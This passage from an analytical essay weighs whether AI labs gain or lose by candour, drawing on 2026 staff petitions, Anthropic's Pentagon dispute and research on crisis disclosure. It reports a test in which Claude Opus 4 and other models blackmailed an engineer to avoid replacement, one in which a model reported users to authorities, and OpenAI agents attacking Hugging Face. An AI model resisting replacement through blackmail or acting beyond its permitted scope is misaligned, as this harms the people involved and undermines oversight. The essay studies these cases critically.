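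The effect on the election was smaller than the effect on office politics. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had taken $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The employees' $200,000 was less than 1% of what Brockman had already given. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees had also given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Sneha Revanur, founder of the AI advocacy group Encode, took the donations as a sign that OpenAI's staff feel free to oppose their leaders. That seems fair, at least for well-paid employees on a political question their company had publicly called a personal choice.

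### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that the technology could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The tools were for use if a slowdown became necessary (Fortune, 2026), and the petition did not ask OpenAI to delay anything.

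Korbak and colleagues report 394 signers from OpenAI, more than had signed on the first day. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on GitHub as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signers on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison gave a total of 1,324 a few days later. If OpenAI's share held steady, about 385 of those signers worked there, so 394 is a plausible later count.

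Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers, 267 people, stayed anonymous. Some may have worried more about online abuse or their visas than about their employers. Still, Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its head of research Mark Chen had all signed under their own names. If people hide their names even when they agree with their bosses, more will presumably do so when they disagree.

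Altman did not sign, but in an interview published the same day he said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. Axios (2026) reported that he later told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company accepted that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The petition is therefore a poor example of staff forcing a company to change its mind. OpenAI's leaders could support it without giving up much, because the signatories asked for tools that did not yet exist and for rules that would bind OpenAI's rivals too.

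OpenAI slowed some of its work that summer, but the signatures don't seem to have been the cause. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work because its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, as Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had many more signers than OpenAI, including its chief executive, so if signatures led companies to pause, we would expect Anthropic to have paused first.

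Despite the August pause, OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September. On that date, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had discussed with staff at an all-hands meeting whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui linked this caution to the recent resignations and warnings from researchers and to the security incidents. A slower pace might also have suited OpenAI commercially, because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity and it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

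In public, OpenAI concentrated on legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. The Trump administration opposed a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause". It also quoted a personal essay by Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, in which he wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". By September, people at several levels of OpenAI were discussing the danger openly, and the company had changed what it asked of Congress more clearly than it had changed its own plans.

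The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assesses catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, and its findings could lead to a pause. OpenAI denied the report and said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A reorganisation would not necessarily weaken the testing, but if it scattered the people who do the tests, they might find it harder to present a shared objection to a launch, even if each of them could speak freely.

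### Evidence from other workplaces

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI labs with franker staff make safer decisions. Researchers have studied similar questions in ordinary companies and in hospitals.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than 1.2 million reports that employees of listed US companies had made through internal systems run by NAVEX Global, a hotline supplier. They compared how heavily each company's staff used the system with the lawsuits and fines the company later faced. They published the full study in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2020. In an earlier summary for *Harvard Business Review*, they reported that companies whose use was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

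Companies with more complaints did not face more lawsuits, which may seem surprising. Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard, found a similar pattern in the 1990s when she compared eight hospital units. The better-led units had more medication errors on record, though she had expected them to have fewer. She attributed this to nurses in those units being less afraid to report mistakes. A sudden rise in safety reports at an AI lab could likewise mean either that the danger has grown or that staff are less afraid to report it.

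The link between reports and lawsuits may not be causal. Suppose half of all companies are well run, and each gets 20 internal reports and 4 lawsuits a year. The rest are badly run, and each gets 10 reports and 6 lawsuits. Companies with more reports would face a third fewer lawsuits even if the reports prevented none. Stubben and Welch used statistical controls for differences between companies, but management quality is hard to measure. Most hotline reports also concern matters that a personnel department knows how to handle, such as harassment or unfair treatment. A warning that a model might deceive its developers is much harder to check.

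Edmondson later defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss. A 2017 meta-analysis by M. Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Psychological safety was associated with more information sharing and learning. Its correlation with task performance was roughly 0.4, which means that variation in one accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the other.

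Much of this research relies on surveys in which people describe their team and its results at the same time. Someone who likes the team may rate everything about it highly. Success can also make people feel safe admitting mistakes. The meta-analysis is decent evidence that frankness and good work occur together, but it can't show how much a lab would gain by encouraging frankness.

A study of surgery comes closer to answering this question. The US Veterans Health Administration trained operating teams to challenge one another over safety risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before and after operations. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 hospitals that had done the training with 34 that had not yet started. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% in the first group and 7% in the second.

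The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody assigned hospitals to the training at random. The trained hospitals began with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations, against 15 in the others, and both groups ended at 14. Some of the trained hospitals' larger fall may have been unusually bad figures returning to normal. The checklists may also have helped on their own.

The briefings did give the team a set time to raise doubts with the surgeon present. An AI company could copy that by having the person who approves a launch first answer each open safety objection in writing. But the results would be harder to judge than in a hospital, because a hospital performs thousands of similar operations and soon learns which patients died, while a lab releases a few very different models a year and hopes never to see the worst outcome.

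### Politics, reputation and release dates

Staff at AI companies have won several disputes about politics, contracts and reputation. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. OpenAI reversed course on its exit contracts just as quickly in 2024, though much of the pressure came from former employees and the press. Such victories can be undone, as when Google removed its pledge on weapons in 2025.

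Warnings about particular models have been less effective. Daniel Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including a "deployment safety board" it ran with Microsoft to review major risks before release, rarely seemed to slow anything down. In his account, reported by NZ Herald, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that the board never approved the test. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed that a small trial had included an early version of it without the board's review.

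In May 2024, according to The Washington Post, OpenAI squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week and invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. Employees complained about the pressure. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Two employees sent emails about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack and met the same concern for the schedule, according to a New York Times story carried by The Straits Times.

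Much of the difference is probably due to what a company stands to lose. Brockman could calm his staff and keep $25 million at the same time. A company that delays a model loses revenue and may lose its lead, and the rival that overtakes it may be no more careful. Political disputes can also involve more employees, because anyone can form a view about a donation. Only a few specialists may understand why a particular test result is alarming, and they are too few to threaten a mass resignation.

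In these cases, staff have visibly changed their companies' politics and contracts more often than their release dates, but the public record probably exaggerates the difference. If an engineer persuades a manager to run another month of tests, outsiders will see only that the model came out in June instead of May.

The Astra pause is the main exception here, and it began with a test result rather than a protest. OpenAI had already committed to act if a model's capabilities reached a certain level, and in August it reminded the public that "we always said we would take action". Employees who reported that Astra might have reached that level therefore did not have to persuade anyone that the finding mattered. The two who complained about monitoring could not point to a similar commitment, so executives could treat their warning as one more consideration to weigh against the launch date.

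## Does openness cost a lab its reputation or earn it one?

Executives who hold back bad news often fear damage to their company's reputation as well as delayed releases. Two episodes at Anthropic help test that fear. In May 2025 the company published a test in which its new model attempted blackmail. In March 2026 a news site published an angry message that Dario Amodei had written for his staff.

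### Amodei's message to his staff

The US Department of War, still widely called the Pentagon, began using Claude in 2024. By early 2026 it wanted the right to put the model to "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop the contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

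Within hours Amodei sent a 1,600-word message to more than 2,000 employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that he called the kind of safeguards in OpenAI's deal "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model can't determine whether a human is supervising it or whose data it is analysing, and that users can often get past its refusals by lying about the data. He also wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which covered exactly the use that worried Anthropic most.

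The rest was more personal. Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch", and TechRadar's *'Straight up lies'* quotes him calling OpenAI's public messaging "mendacious".

The Information published the message on 4 March. As The Information pointed out, Amodei had until then kept his temper in public, even when Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with him, called him a "liar" with a "God-complex".

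The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's "tone". He said that Anthropic had not leaked it or asked anyone else to, that he had written it on "a difficult day for the company", and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He called it out of date but did not withdraw any particular claim. Events had already borne out some of his criticism. Altman had admitted that OpenAI's deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI had added stronger wording on surveillance.

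The insults hurt Anthropic most among its supporters. Nolan reported a backlash from several people who had broadly sympathised with the company, and critics pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits. Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of national security policy, had also said that OpenAI was working to get the designation removed. Altman responded indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike whoever is in power.

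### The leak and the dispute

Anthropic was in serious trouble with the government before the leak, so the two are easy to confuse. On 27 February, Fortune (2026) reported both the Pentagon's attacks on Anthropic and praise for the company's stand, including from Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who called its statement "a beautiful act of integrity and principle".

Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, blamed the leak for much of what followed. His sources said the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, but the leaked message infuriated officials and "egged them on" to carry out the threatened designation. The Information wrote that the message had "derailed talks".

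The dates support only part of this. Judge Rita Lin found that Hegseth had signed the formal designation on 3 March, the day before the message appeared, so the leak cannot have caused the decision. His written determination did not mention the message, and Lin saw no sign in the record that officials knew of it.

The message may have ended the negotiations. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei revised contract wording and telling him "I think we are very close here". After Amodei apologised, Michael announced on X that no negotiation was active. Anthropic also received Hegseth's letter on 4 March, a day after he signed it. Officials may have held the letter while Michael tried for a deal and sent it when they saw the message, or it may have taken a day to arrive. Knowing what time it was sent would help settle this.

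Two courts have since ruled on why the government acted, and neither attributed the action to the leak. On 27 August Lin held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her evidence included a 2 March memo in which the Pentagon complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a broader law, by two votes to one. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on AI regulation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear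 the case, which was still open in November.

If Lin is right, openness did harm Anthropic greatly, but through statements Amodei made deliberately in public. The punishment could also have made other companies more guarded. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that it would "chill open deliberation" about the technology. In the appeals court's view, however, Anthropic would have faced the same exclusion if it had refused the contract term quietly.

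Customers mostly reacted to the dispute too. Claude had become the top free app in Apple's App Store, and more people were uninstalling ChatGPT. Anthropic's revenue run rate had risen from $14 billion to about $19 billion in a few weeks. The designation then prompted worried inquiries from more than 100 business customers. Axios reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded the company could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon. By October, Anthropic's annual revenue was about $48 billion, based on the figures in Senator Moreno's letter, so any customers it lost over the leak were too few to show in its revenue.

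Relations with the White House also improved quickly for a time. On 17 April Amodei was due to meet Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, because officials wanted access to Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at breaching cyber defences. A source close to the talks told Axios that it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without it. Mythos probably helped relations more than the apology had, but the White House still forced two of the company's models offline in June.

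The leak therefore most clearly lost Anthropic some goodwill among allies and possibly a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic's staff may also have lost some of Amodei's openness. Albergotti describes Amodei's long habit of sharing his thoughts openly on Slack and trusting employees to keep them confidential, and hopes that he will become "more mature and calculating". If he did, he would embarrass the company less, but he would also tell his staff less.

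### The blackmail test

Anthropic published the blackmail result in May 2025, in the 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the test. Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it with a newer system and was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences and designed the scenario so that it had to choose between accepting its replacement and manipulating someone. It often threatened to reveal the affair. It made this threat in 84% of runs when the emails said that the new system shared its values.

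Headlines said that the model "resorted to blackmail", often with little about the artificial set-up. Another test in the same document, in which the model reported its users' apparent wrongdoing to the authorities, caused a separate row on social media. Some people said they now distrusted both the model and Anthropic. Goldman and some researchers who rely on such reports praised the company's openness, but Goldman feared that the backlash would lead other companies to say less.

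The coverage was unfair to Anthropic in one respect. In June 2025 its researchers put 16 models from several developers through a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%. For the month before that, readers had associated the fault with the one company that had looked for it and published what it found, while rivals that stayed silent benefited from the kind of doubt that Dye modelled.

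Goldman's fear about rivals is hard to test because some of them were already disclosing little. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, which one governance expert called "meager". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Not every rival became less open afterwards. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. But xAI had released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and took more than a month to produce one. Anthropic had hoped to start what its product lead Michael Gerstenhaber called a "race to the top", and disclosure has improved in places since. But California and the EU now require some disclosure, so nobody can say how much of the improvement Anthropic's example caused.

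Anthropic's business did not visibly suffer either. The company reported that its run-rate revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. Revenue might have grown faster without the headlines, but they did not drive most customers away.

In May 2025, Anthropic chose the day, explained the test in its own words, and could immediately say that it was releasing the model under stricter safeguards than any before. It lacked these advantages the following March. Researchers who study how companies handle crises have tried to measure the value of such advantages.

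### What crisis research says

The most widely used theory comes from the communication scholar Timothy Coombs, who set it out in full in 2007. He argued that a crisis damages a company's reputation mainly to the extent that people hold the company responsible, and that its response should match the blame. He sorted crises into three groups:

| Type of crisis | Example | Blame | Suggested response |
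|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | A false rumour, or a stranger tampering with a product | Low | Deny a false rumour; otherwise give the facts |
| Accidental | Equipment failing without warning | Moderate | Diminish: explain that the company did not intend the harm or could not control it |
| Preventable | Managers knowingly taking a risk with customers' safety | High | Rebuild: apologise and compensate |

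A company with a bad record should be more accommodating than the type of crisis alone suggests, because people will blame it more. Any company's first duty, though, is to tell people how to protect themselves.

By these standards, Amodei's message was a preventable crisis, and he combined an apology with the excuse that it had been a difficult day. Meta tried to diminish its responsibility by calling its chatbot rules erroneous, a poor response given that several departments had approved them. OpenAI came closer to rebuilding in August 2026, when it wrote that its staff should have responded sooner to the signs before the Hugging Face attack.

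Experiments support Coombs's view of blame better than his view that companies should match their response to the type of crisis. An-Sofie Claeys, Verolien Cauberghe and Patrick Vyncke (2010) showed 316 people one of nine versions of a story about a company. Each version paired one of three types of crisis with an attempt to deny it, diminish it or rebuild the company's reputation. Preventable crises did the most harm. Rebuilding restored the company's reputation best overall, and matching the response to the crisis made no clear difference.

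In a 2016 meta-analysis, Liang Ma and Mengqi Zhan found a correlation of roughly −0.5 between how much people blamed a company for a crisis and how well they regarded it. The correlation between using a recommended crisis response and reputation was only about 0.2. Squared, these correlations mean that blame accounts for about 25% of the variation in reputation and the response for about 4%. This suggests that avoiding a preventable failure helps a company's reputation far more than describing one well.

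Researchers have also studied whether it helps a company to reveal bad news before others do. Trial lawyers have long done this with the weak points in their own case, a tactic called "stealing thunder". Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) had students read about a crisis that either the company or someone else had revealed. The students found the company more credible when it spoke first, and those who found it more credible considered the crisis less severe. In three experiments, Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe (2014) found that people also trusted a company more, and were more willing to choose its products, when it revealed the bad news itself. The benefit was larger for companies that already had a poor reputation.

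Speaking first can reduce the need for an elaborate response. Claeys and Cauberghe (2012) found that when a company broke the news itself, giving the plain facts worked as well as apologising. An apology helped when somebody else broke the news.

The press is less forgiving than the students were. Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper (2003) ran a similar test with working and student journalists, who considered a company's spokesperson more credible for volunteering bad news but also found the story more interesting and did not write it up more favourably. That fits Anthropic's experience in May 2025, when researchers admired its candour but headline writers focused on the blackmail.

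These experiments have limits. Most participants read about an unfamiliar or invented company, answered questions immediately, and had nothing at stake. No rival was advertising a similar product without mentioning its faults. Most importantly, the studies compared companies that reveal their own bad news with companies whose bad news someone else reveals. They didn't include companies whose bad news never comes out, which is the outcome executives who stay silent hope for.

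### Hospitals that admit mistakes

Hospitals provide evidence from real disputes. Lawyers traditionally advised doctors to say little after an error, for the same reasons AI companies' lawyers recommend silence. From 2001 the University of Michigan's health system instead investigated injuries, told patients what had gone wrong, and apologised and offered compensation when its care had been at fault. It defended itself in court when it believed the care had been reasonable.

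Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims for compensation fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000, and the time to settle a typical claim fell from about 16 months to 11. Total liability costs fell by more than half.

The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the programme. Michigan's health system also employed its own doctors and insured itself, so it could accept blame and pay a patient without persuading a separate insurer, which many hospitals can't do.

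Later results were weaker. In 2018 Kachalia and another team reported on four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted a similar programme, and this time they included comparison hospitals. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the programme hospitals, but most other measures did not change significantly. Liability did not get worse at any of the four, which is useful evidence against the fear that admitting errors leads to many more lawsuits.

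Research on apology laws is less encouraging. Most American states have passed laws that keep a doctor's apology out of court, although many, like California's, protect only expressions of sympathy. Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu (2011) found that such laws sped up settlements and reduced payments for the most serious injuries. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019) later examined claims against doctors in one specialty, using data from a national insurer. Doctors who did not regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued after their state passed an apology law, and their average payment rose. The laws made little difference for surgeons.

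McMichael and colleagues suggested that an apology can alert a patient to an error they would otherwise have missed. Surgical errors are often obvious anyway, which would explain why surgeons saw little change. The laws also encouraged doctors to say sorry without requiring anyone to investigate or pay, whereas Michigan investigated and paid. Together the studies suggest that an apology alone is risky, and that admitting fault is safer for an institution that also makes amends.

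All of these studies measured claims and costs, which are only a rough guide to reputation. AI companies also differ from hospitals in that an injured patient usually knows which hospital to blame, while someone whose data an AI agent has copied may never find out. An AI company that confesses is therefore more often, like McMichael's non-surgeons, telling people about an injury they had not noticed, though they may be the people who most need to know.

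### What outside graders reward

AI companies can earn credit for openness from people who compare them professionally. The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including information sharing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* explains that the reviewers relied largely on public documents, research and press reports, supplemented by a survey of the companies.

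| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | D− | No |

Each of the top three companies got its best grade in information sharing. The reviewers credited Anthropic with publishing both the guidelines for its models' behaviour and the standing instructions it gives them. Openness was not the only reason Anthropic came first, since averaging the other five grades leaves the top four in the same order. But openness may still have raised some of those five grades, because reviewers can't give credit for safeguards they don't know about.

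Answering the survey did not by itself earn a company much credit. Z.ai, a Chinese company, answered it and got the same information-sharing grade as Alibaba and xAI, which did not. Openness did not prevent criticism either. Anthropic had been open about dropping its pause commitment, but the Future of Life Institute still told it to reverse the decision.

The index covers what companies publish and do, but includes little about how frankly their staff speak. It covers whistleblowing policies, and Meta lost marks for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. But the reviewers could not read internal messages, so a lab whose engineers were afraid to object could still score well by publishing thorough documents. The index also uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI got its B− for information sharing before outsiders knew about the employees' emails on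 monitoring.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, and several of the reviewers who grade companies for it are well-known advocates of the same cause. Mistral complained that the grading method penalises companies that release their models for anyone to modify. A high grade is good evidence that a company has impressed people who worry about AI safety, but not that customers, investors or the White House will think better of it. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that these audiences can disagree sharply.

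### When disclosure pays

For a company that cares only about its reputation, whether to announce a failure depends on how likely the news is to come out anyway. Suppose the company would lose 6 units of goodwill by announcing the failure and 10 if a reporter revealed it first. Its expected loss from staying silent is 10 multiplied by the chance of exposure, so it does better to speak if that chance is above 60%. The experiments on stealing thunder are evidence that a company usually loses less by announcing a failure than by having it exposed, but they don't measure how likely exposure is.

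The likelihood of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know. More than 2,000 people received Amodei's message. If each of them independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it to a reporter, the chance of a leak was about 86%. With the same odds, a worrying test result known to 20 people would have a 2% chance of leaking.

Making amends also strengthens the case for disclosure. If repairing the fault and compensating the victims at the time of the announcement cuts the loss from disclosure from 6 units to 3, disclosure becomes worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 30%. The Michigan programme is the best evidence for this, though it had no control group.

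Disclosure is most likely to help a lab's reputation when the news would come out anyway and the lab both speaks first and repairs the harm. Anthropic spoke first in its blackmail report and partly met the repair condition, since nobody had been hurt and the company had tightened its safeguards. Speaking first helps much less when the audience is a government that dislikes the message and can punish the speaker, as Lin found the Pentagon had done.

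When only a few people know about a failure, silence will usually look like the safer choice to the company, however much the public needs the information. The company can make silence safer still by telling fewer of its staff. Laws that require disclosure and protect whistleblowers matter most in these cases, because they make exposure more likely and increase the penalties for concealment.
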